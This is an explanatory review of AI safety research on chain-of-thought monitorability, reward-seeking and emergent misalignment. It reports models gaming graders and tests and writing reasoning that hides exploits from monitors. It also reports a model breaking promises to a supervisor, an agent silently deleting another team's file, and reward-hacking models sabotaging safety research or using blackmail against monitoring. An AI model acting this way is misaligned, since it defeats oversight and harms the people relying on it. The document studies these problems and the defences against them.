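What Mythos Preview inherited from earlier models may matter more than the accidents. Early in its training, it learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent. In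 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in its pre-deployment tests.

### Spillover from answers to reasoning

Claude models seem to put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. Redwood Research guesses that this comes largely from training, but that the accidental exposures were not the main cause. The model may not distinguish sharply between thinking and answering, so training its answers could also change its reasoning.

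Researchers have demonstrated this effect, called feedback spillover, in small models. They rewarded the models for solving a task and penalised some property of the answer, without ever scoring the reasoning. With $R$ for the task reward and $P$ for the penalty, the update is

$$\Delta\theta \propto (R-P)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x) + (R-P)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)$$

The first term changes how likely the reasoning $c$ is after the prompt $x$, and the second changes how likely the answer $y$ is after $x$ and $c$.

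Spillover can come from either term. The second trains the model to write answers that avoid the penalty, and because the same weights produce the reasoning, the habit can carry over. The first reinforces any reasoning that tends to come before an unpenalised answer. Suppose a model always solves the task by looking up the solution, and half of its chains of thought mention this. The answer mentions the lookup 80% of the time when the chain of thought does, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If the reward is 1 for solving the task, with a penalty of 1 for mentioning the lookup in the answer, the average reward is 0.2 when the reasoning mentions the lookup and 0.8 when it doesn't. Subtracting the overall mean of 0.5 gives multipliers of −0.3 and +0.3, so training makes the reasoning less open even though no grader has read it.

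Using separate models for the reasoning and the answer addresses one mechanism, because the two then share no weights. Reward targeting addresses the other by leaving $P$ out of the first term. In the example, both kinds of reasoning would then earn 1, so training would favour neither.

The researchers tried both remedies in three settings, averaging ten runs for each result:

- **Looking up the answer.** Qwen3-8B could reliably solve a puzzle only by reading the answer in the script that checked it. When its output was penalised for referring to the script, it still submitted the right answer nearly every time, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often. The two remedies together removed the spillover and kept the reward high.
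- **Factoring a derivative.** A Qwen model with 14 billion weights had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing out the expanded derivative in its answer. The expanded form disappeared from its reasoning too. Both remedies together restored most of it at the same reward.
- **Following a hint.** Qwen3-4B could find the right answer only from a hint in the question. A penalty for mentioning the hint in the answer also made the reasoning mention it much less often, although the model still used it. Each remedy alone kept the reasoning open but lowered the reward, and the two together reduced the reward to nearly zero.

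According to *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that spillover from training on outputs alone can obscure the reasoning on tasks not used in training as well. Reasoning can also become harder to monitor without any penalty: in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), a monitor that read the reasoning became much less accurate in two of three environments when models were trained on the task reward alone. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward reduced the monitor's accuracy further in those two environments and also reduced it in the third.

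In the three spillover settings, however, the models left out only what they didn't need to write down. A model that must work through a problem in several steps is less free to omit them. Anthropic relies on a version of this argument. It does not trust Mythos Preview's written reasoning to be complete, but it expects that if a topic is missing from it, the model is not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about that topic. Spillover is therefore more worrying for misbehaviour that takes little thought.

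### The KL penalty as a reward on reasoning

The KL penalty can affect every token a model writes, including its reasoning. In the lie-detector experiments, it helped keep models honest. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported preliminary evidence that it can also make a model's reasoning less faithful, meaning the reasoning no longer matches what the model does.

In one experiment, Olmo-3-32B, an open-weight model, was trained on coding problems that it could solve less than 2% of the time. It was told about three ways to exploit the tests and asked not to use them, but it learned to use them anyway. Its reasoning usually described the exploit when there was no KL penalty, but was less faithful with the penalty in each of three repeated runs. Qwen-2.5-32B's reasoning was often unfaithful even without the penalty, and almost always unfaithful with it.

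The researchers' explanation is that the penalty acts as a small extra reward on each token for reasoning that the reference model would also be likely to write. At the experiment's $\beta$ of 0.02, starting to describe the exploit would reduce the reward by about 0.12 if training had made that 500 times more likely. If the model had to work out the exploit in writing, the reward for passing the tests would easily outweigh this penalty. But these exploits were simple enough to use without any written reasoning, so the model passed the tests either way. The penalty then pulled the reasoning back towards what the reference model would have written about an ordinary coding problem. In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, the penalty was a hidden $R_{\text{cot}}$ in conflict with the reward for passing the tests.

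Applying the KL penalty only to the code roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. That supports the explanation but leaves about half of the unfaithful reasoning unexplained. The remainder could be partly due to shared weights, since the penalty still kept the code close to the reference model's and the same weights produce the reasoning. The same three exploits also worked on every problem, which made them unusually easy to learn without thinking. It isn't publicly known how many leading developers use a KL penalty, so the effect on their models is hard to estimate.

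The researchers also rewarded faithfulness directly, subtracting 0.5 when a language model judged the reasoning unfaithful, compared with a reward of 4 for a successful exploit. The reasoning became faithful despite the KL penalty. $R_{\text{cot}}$ now favoured accurate descriptions of the cheating, so it no longer conflicted with the reward for cheating. But the models that cheated openly behaved worse on other tests of misalignment than the model that cheated silently. The researchers suggest that a model may internalise cheating more deeply when it reasons about it explicitly.

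*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a related method that needs neither a judge nor labels. It adds a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. This improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor. In models without this problem, it made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning.

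## Learning the task or pleasing the grader

Even when developers don't base the reward on a model's reasoning, they may not know what the model has learned to aim for. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that tries to do what the user asked can earn the same reward as one that tries to satisfy the grader.

Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It differs from reward hacking. A model that always marks difficult tests as "skip" exploits the scoring, but may do so out of narrow habit, without representing a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

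### Opposite beliefs about the same grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this disposition in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took four snapshots from a single reinforcement learning run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, a late snapshot answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones.

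Prompts like that are an unreliable measure, because capable models may suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore changed what the snapshots believed through further training on invented documents:

1. They generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and style guides, in which OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code, and a matching set in which users prefer single ones. The documents describe what each party wants and never show an AI acting on it.
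2. They trained one copy of a snapshot on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks.

If $R$ is the rate of double quotation marks, $G$ the grader's preference and $U$ the users', the gap in the grader's favour is

$$R(G_{\text{double}},U_{\text{single}}) - R(G_{\text{single}},U_{\text{double}})$$

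With rates of 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap.

The two parties' preferences must conflict. In an earlier version, the documents described only one party's preference, and the models guessed that the others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

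The full experiment used three neutral choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. This gave six pairs of parties and 36 retrained copies of each snapshot. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the other three parties grew from the earliest snapshot to the latest. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those three against each other, so the later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main task sets.

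In a further test, the researchers replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed the two. The table shows how often the model broke its promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

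| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% is as informative as the 87% because the leadership in that condition wanted the task finished, so the late snapshot's honesty also went against what it had learned its developers wanted. The 87% was close to the late snapshot's rate before it read any documents. On a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early snapshot and large for the late one.

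### Controls and limits

To check that the method could identify which party a model favoured, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to favour the grader, one to favour users and one to favour the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three task sets, it worked for two of the models, but the one trained to favour users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader.

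They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned less from the training. None of the documents mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the cheating seems to have come with a broader sensitivity to graders.

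The researchers examined several other explanations for the larger gaps in later snapshots and found none adequate. These included later snapshots absorbing the documents better, or reasoning for longer and so having more chances to recall them. An accidental bias, such as more believable documents about the grader, could distort the size of a gap but would not explain why it grew between snapshots.

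The run had no safety training, so the experiment cannot show how the released o3 or any other finished model behaves. Safety training might replace reward-seeking with something better, or it might only teach a reward-seeker that graders now reward good behaviour, which would improve its test results without changing its aims. Some preliminary evidence supports the second possibility. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that training against scheming carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

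The experiment also covers only one run, with no comparison run with different graders or tasks. It can show that sensitivity to the grader rose during reinforcement learning, but not which feature of the training raised it. The gap does not show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

Højmark and colleagues also cite OpenAI work from March 2026 in which Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied "metagaming", which is reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario in the prompt. Metagaming became more common over the same o3 run, which fits the trend. But such reasoning often doesn't match the model's final action. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late snapshots reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

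A model's activations can reveal awareness of a grader that it doesn't express in its text. Anthropic's monitor found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Probes showed that Claude Fable 5 distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and increasingly so during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so it was using that representation.

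### How a trait spreads

Reward-seeking gets a model no extra reward when the grader is right, so the rise of reward-seeking needs an explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace verbal arguments about this with measurement. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on a range of models and reinforcement learning set-ups.

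An older equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, captures the basic effect, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* applies it to reinforcement learning. A trait is any property of a model's outputs, such as reasoning about the grader. Let $z$ be 1 for outputs that have the trait and 0 for those that don't, and let $p$ be the share that have it. If an update multiplies the probability of each output by $1+\eta(R-\bar R)$, where $R$ is its reward, $\bar R$ the average reward and $\eta$ the step size, the share changes by

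$$\Delta p = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,z) = \eta\,p(1-p)\,(\bar R_1-\bar R_0)$$

Here $\bar R_1$ is the average reward of outputs with the trait, and $\bar R_0$ is the average reward of outputs without it. The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}$ is positive when outputs with the trait tend to get higher rewards. It is zero on average for the coin-toss rewards that improved Qwen, so those gains needed another explanation.

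Consider a model with two traits, of which only the first affects the reward:

| Checks its work | Reasons about the grader | Share of outputs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 20% | 0.8 |
| Yes | No | 20% | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | 10% | 0.4 |
| No | No | 50% | 0.4 |

The average reward is 0.56. The covariance with reward is 0.096 for checking and 0.032 for reasoning about the grader. With $\eta$ at 0.5, one update raises checking from 40% to 44.8% and reasoning about the grader from 30% to 31.6%. Reasoning about the grader spreads because outputs that have it are more likely to include checking. If it were equally common in outputs with and without checking, it would stay at 30%.

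In the toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking*, the equation matched the observed changes very closely. This simple version of the equation assumes that reinforcing one output doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others. But in a neural network, all outputs depend on the same weights, so reinforcing a way of thinking on one task can make it more common on other tasks.

### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

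The essay *Physics of RL* bases an argument on that carry-over. It uses a toy model to study when training selects for reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning, and hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, at a fixed amount of compute, more varied training has the same effect on any strategy that works across environments.

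Suppose developers can run 1,000 updates, and a successful strategy earns one point more than the alternatives. With $\eta$ at 0.01, each update multiplies the odds of that strategy by about $e^{0.01}$, and 1,000 updates multiply them by about 22,000. At the start, a habit that works in only one environment is 1,000 times as common as working out what the grader checks. If all the updates come from that environment, both strategies grow by the same factor, so the habit remains 1,000 times as common.

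Suppose the developers spread the same 1,000 updates over ten environments, each with its own successful habit. Each habit gets 100 updates, which multiply its odds by only 2.7. Figuring out the grader's criteria works in all ten, so if practice in one environment carries over fully to the others, the odds of doing this still grow by a factor of 22,000, and it ends up about eight times as common as the local habit. *Physics of RL* also finds that a greater variety of environments can make up for a lower starting probability of reward-seeking. On a log-log plot of variety against starting probability, the boundary at which reward-seeking takes over is nearly a straight line.

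But this arithmetic applies equally to any general strategy. Working out what the user wants and doing it also succeeds in all ten environments, and so does careful checking. If these strategies earn as much as reward-seeking and carry over between environments equally well, variety multiplies them all by 22,000, and whichever was most common at the start remains the most common. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that models will come to pursue reward or anything similar, partly because some training techniques can make well-intentioned motivations score almost as well.

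*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that motivations, like outputs, must occur in training before reward can strengthen them. If a model approaches nearly every task by considering what the user needs, training has few grader-focused attempts to reinforce.

There is also some direct evidence that reinforcement learning can spread good traits. OpenAI trained a model with a small amount of reinforcement learning on realistic conversations about health, education, law and other subjects, rewarding traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. On over 80% of more than 50 separate tests of alignment and beneficial behaviour, it scored better than a model trained with the same amount of compute. The model may have learned the traits themselves, but a reward-seeker that recognised the tests and had learned what they rewarded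 could improve in the same way. Retraining the model on opposite beliefs about its grader would be a more informative check.

How often graders make mistakes may matter more than variety. Suppose that in 2% of episodes the grader rewards an exploit and gives nothing for the intended solution. Pleasing the grader then gets an average reward of 1, and doing what the user wants gets 0.98. With $\eta$ at 0.01, the 0.02 difference raises the relative odds of pleasing the grader by only 22% over 1,000 updates, but by a factor of about 22,000 over 50,000. Variety makes the problem worse if it brings in poorly checked environments, and may help if the errors differ so much that learning to exploit one doesn't help with exploiting others.

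### Cheating rates in released models

Released models differ enormously in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on December 1, 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For the 20 models tested, it reports the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
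|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

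These rates don't show which training choice made the difference. The models differ in their pretraining data, size, reinforcement learning tasks, graders and safety training, and developers publish little about most of these. Google DeepMind's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. OpenAI's results have varied too. In June 2026, the evaluator METR recorded a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though its tasks were different from Gray Swan's. Finding the cause would require comparing two versions of the same model that differ in only one training choice.

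The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, the institute found no relation between a model's capability and how much it cheated, and its researchers suspect that training and alignment techniques are responsible. These findings narrow the possibilities slightly but leave most of the differences in the list above.

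A low cheating rate also doesn't show what a model is aiming for. Both a model that cared about the task and a reward-seeker that realised the test was measuring cheating would rarely cheat. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, which prevents models from memorising them but not from recognising them as tests.

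## Making the unwanted solution unnecessary

Developers often can't repair a flawed grader or dataset before training, so some methods leave the flaw in place and change what the model has to learn to satisfy the grader or fit the data. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In the original 2025 example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

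### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrated it with maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted GPT-4.1 to learn the capitals but not the Spanish:

1. They put "You always speak in Spanish" before every question and left the answers unchanged.
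2. They fine-tuned the model as usual. It could already speak Spanish on request, so it had little to learn about that. Nothing in the prompt asked for capitals, so it had to learn those.
3. They removed the instruction and tested the model on ordinary requests. It answered in English, often in capitals.

Step 2 works because, when a model learns to imitate an answer, each update raises the score of the next token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.02 to 0.95, the push towards that word falls from 0.98 to 0.05.

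The separation wasn't always complete. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn capitalisation less well. A small Qwen model answered in capitalised English 75% of the time when the test prompt asked it to be concise, but only 35% of the time without that request.

A second paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), gives a rough formula for the change in a trait once the instruction is gone:

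$$\Delta T_{\text{default}} = k\,\big(T^{*} - T_{\text{prompted}}\big)$$

Here $T^{*}$ is the level of the trait that the training signal rewards, and $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the level the untrained model shows when given the instruction. The factor $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose every training answer is in Spanish, the instruction already produces Spanish 95% of the time, and $k$ is 1. Training with the instruction then adds only 5 percentage points of Spanish to the model's default behaviour. Training without it would add 100 points if the model never spoke Spanish by default. Capitals, the wanted habit, rise by 100 points either way. If $k$ were 0.5, both habits would increase by only half as much.

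The formula also predicts when inoculation will damage something useful. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. When they asked for brevity during training, the model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training but learned almost none of the brevity. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already elicited some of both traits.

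Tan and colleagues tested whether the instruction works only if it draws on something the model has learned. They first taught a model that "Alice" speaks German, then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." The prompt kept German from spreading to another persona, but not in a model that had never learned about Alice. However, a prompt's meaning doesn't fully determine whether it works. When the unwanted trait was a fondness for owls, a prompt about hating owls worked and one about loving birds did not.

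### Flawed data

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on four datasets that taught a useful skill together with a bad habit. In one, every solution to a programming problem returned the value that the visible test expected. During training, they told Qwen-2-7B to write code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. When tested without this instruction, the model solved more problems and hard-coded fewer answers than one trained normally. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also did better than it had before training, probably because the flawed solutions still taught it Python syntax and how to follow a request.

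In the second dataset, restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that a model lost by relying on this pattern. The third dataset consisted of toxic but persuasive replies from an online forum. Four of five instructions reduced harassment more than a safety instruction given at test time did.

The method was fragile on the fourth dataset. In each conversation, a user proposed a correct answer to a maths problem, and the model praised the user and agreed. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user was correct made it less likely to accept wrong answers later. Changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but not the agreement.

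Developers can screen instructions before training by measuring how strongly each one produces the bad habit. In four of the five cases tested, this measure correlated with how well the instruction worked, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made Qwen-2-7B hard-code answers before training, so by this measure they should have had no effect, but they worked. The model had not yet learned to follow instructions, and may have learned to do so during the same training.

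Preliminary experiments suggested that the method becomes less effective over longer training. Two of six models became more likely to misbehave when asked to. The method also requires a developer to describe the bad habit, so the developer must already know what it is.

### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

These experiments used fixed answers, but the same problem can arise in reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used invented documents or hints in the prompt to tell models about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained the models in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

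*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's study. The prompt was present both when the model generated its attempts and when it learned from them. Training a model to imitate stored attempts, with a prompt permitting cheating added to them, did not prevent misalignment. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations eliminated misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70% remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

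MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that pretraining text associates cheating with bad character. A model rewarded for cheating when it is forbidden may therefore learn to be the kind of character that cheats. If the prompt permits cheating, the same action no longer implies bad character.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), an independent study, supports the main result. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect so that honest solutions failed. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt. They were also more willing to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules and to use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Models trained with a prompt stating that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" cheated too, but their misalignment scores were close to those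 of models that never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. They then ran the same reinforcement learning without the prompt. The model endorsed the idea in interviews and defended it in debates, but learning to cheat made it more misaligned than the models without the documents. Its four runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Similar documents did create a new association between cheating and a preference for judging actions by their consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can add an association more easily than they can override one from pretraining. They tested only one model in one environment.

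Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's findings have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models reliably learned to cheat but only sometimes became misaligned more broadly. Among the prompts they tried, average misalignment was highest with one that asked the model to cheat, the opposite of Anthropic's result. But misalignment was rare and the error bars were wide, so they say it is hard to conclude much from the comparison.

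Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that learning to cheat led to almost no wider misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on varied coding environments without telling the models about the exploits. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried the reverse of inoculation, calling cheating profoundly unsafe and forbidding it. Cheating dropped briefly and then returned, but wider misalignment still didn't appear. According to MacDiarmid and colleagues' account, breaking such a rule should have made misalignment worse.

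Both models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on fixed examples, so they weren't immune. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the invented documents in earlier studies may have taught models to treat reward hacking as a single trait with a bad reputation, while models that discover many separate exploits may learn only a set of techniques. Even with fixed examples, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that only 2 of 12 open models consistently became broadly misaligned. The models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping training early avoided misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance.

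### Behaviour that returns with a cue

Inoculation doesn't necessarily keep the unwanted behaviour out of the weights. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated in nearly 100% of attempts when the prompt was present and almost never without it. That is a good result only if nothing in deployment resembles the prompt.

Dubiński and colleagues tested how close the resemblance must be. They used a dataset in which 90 answers matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. They then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which largely suppressed this behavior in nine. Putting the prompt back raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some models also identified as Hitler when told "When roleplaying, be funny!"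 or even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Far fewer prompts triggered the behavior after training with a different inoculation prompt, so the size of the problem depends heavily on how the inoculation prompt is worded.

Training a model on its own answers reduced misalignment on unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using prompts that instructed it to do so. When the same instruction was present at test time, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. With its own answers, harmless and opposite versions of the instruction no longer triggered any misalignment. Including written reasoning also reduced misalignment. With the original instruction, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the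 time, compared with 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning.

These differences may explain why inoculation did better at Anthropic, where models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues add that cheating on tests is milder than imitating Hitler, so its link to bad character may be easier to break. They did not test reinforcement learning. Like gradient routing, inoculation may confine the unwanted behaviour to one place, but that place is a set of prompts, which developers can't delete.

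### Removing or supplying a direction

Two related methods change activations instead of prompts. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations while the model trains. They looked for directions in the activations, read the text that activated each one most strongly, and chose the directions that seemed to represent unwanted concepts. For each chosen direction $w$, the method subtracts the part of each activation that lies along $w$, as in the deletion test for whether a network relies on a feature.

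Here, though, the developers delete the direction $w$ only during training. Moving an activation along $w$ then has no effect on the later layers, so no gradient pushes it that way. On the insecure-code task, the method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at its training task. Casademunt and colleagues also applied it to two multiple-choice tasks in which an unwanted cue predicted the right answer in training.

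Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), does the opposite and adds the unwanted direction. To find it, researchers have a model answer the same questions with an "evil" prompt and with a helpful one, and subtract the average activations of the helpful answers from those of the evil ones. With the resulting vector $e$, the operation during training is

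$$\tilde h = h + \alpha e$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. As Lambert explains, the weights then don't have to supply that shift to fit the data.

Suppose the easiest way to fit some bad training data is to move an activation 4 units in the evil direction. Normally, training changes the weights to supply all 4. If steering supplies them instead, the weights don't need to change, and the activation returns to its old value when steering stops. If steering supplies 6, training changes the weights to subtract 2, and the finished model is less evil in this direction than it was at the start. Ablation would erase the 4 units however the weights produced them, so the model would have to fit the data some other way.

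In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared preventative steering with several alternatives on harmful code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. When models were trained on fixed examples, preventative steering was excellent at preventing emergent misalignment, and the answers stayed coherent. But it also made models worse at learning the narrow behaviour in the data, and in reinforcement learning it could stop them from learning a harmless task. One likely reason is that a model in reinforcement learning has to produce good answers itself before it can learn from them, and the evil direction interferes with that.

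Inoculation worked well in their 32-billion-weight model but less well in the 7-billion-weight one. Inoculation also reduced learning of the narrow behaviour, whereas Tan and colleagues had found that their inoculated models still wrote insecure code. A KL penalty also prevented misalignment, but it made models poor at an arithmetic task that required them to behave very differently from before.

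*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method closer to training against a probe. The method identifies internal features that changed in a model that had already become misaligned, then repeats the training with a penalty for moving those features in the same direction.

### The easiest available solution

Neel Nanda, who worked on concept ablation, has argued that such interventions don't have to be very robust. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route to a low loss. If the model has an acceptable way to do well, the intervention only has to make the unwanted way harder than that. In symbols, let $c_a$ and $c_u$ be the amounts of training that the acceptable and unwanted solutions need, and let $b$ be the amount the intervention adds to the unwanted one. The acceptable solution is then easier if

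$$b > c_a - c_u$$

If the acceptable solution takes 1,200 updates to learn and the unwanted one takes 1,000, an intervention that adds 300 updates to the unwanted one is enough, even if a model could eventually get around it. If no acceptable solution exists, $c_a$ is infinite and no finite obstacle is enough.

Emergent misalignment fits the argument well. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, but that solution is harder to learn. Kaczér and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that general misalignment needs smaller weight changes than narrow misalignment and is more stable. Weight size also helped determine whether small networks memorised sums or learned to add. Soligo and colleagues suppressed general misalignment with a KL penalty, but it returned after very little training without the penalty. The easier solution was still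 available, so the penalty had to stay in place as long as the model trained on the bad data.

The incorrect tests in Jose and Stastny's experiment show a limit of the argument. Honest code always failed these tests, so no prompt could make it score well, and the inoculated models cheated too. But the prompt made it easier for them to cheat without becoming malicious than to become malicious as well. The argument therefore has to be applied separately to the cheating and to its wider effects. The experiments on hard-coded solutions are consistent with this. When Wichers and colleagues made half of the training solutions correct, all of their instructions produced a better model than the original, compared with two of four when every solution was hard-coded.

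Adding good data can also make the unwanted solution harder. Kaczér and colleagues got their best overall results by mixing in ordinary conversations that a misaligned model predicted much worse than an aligned one did. A model that became malicious in general would have a higher loss on those conversations, but a model could avoid that loss by being malicious only in other contexts. Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern when they mixed insecure code with randomly chosen helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

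## Should a model's internals be used in training?

Concept ablation and preventative steering both use a model's activations to control what it learns. Many safety researchers object to any use of a model's internals in training, because they want to reserve the tools for reading those internals for checking the model after training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned ones that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz turned this objection into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). The rule is that developers should train only on a model's final output, and not on the results of analysing how the model arrives at it, because that analysis is how they find out that a model is misbehaving. This covers the written chain of thought as well as activations.

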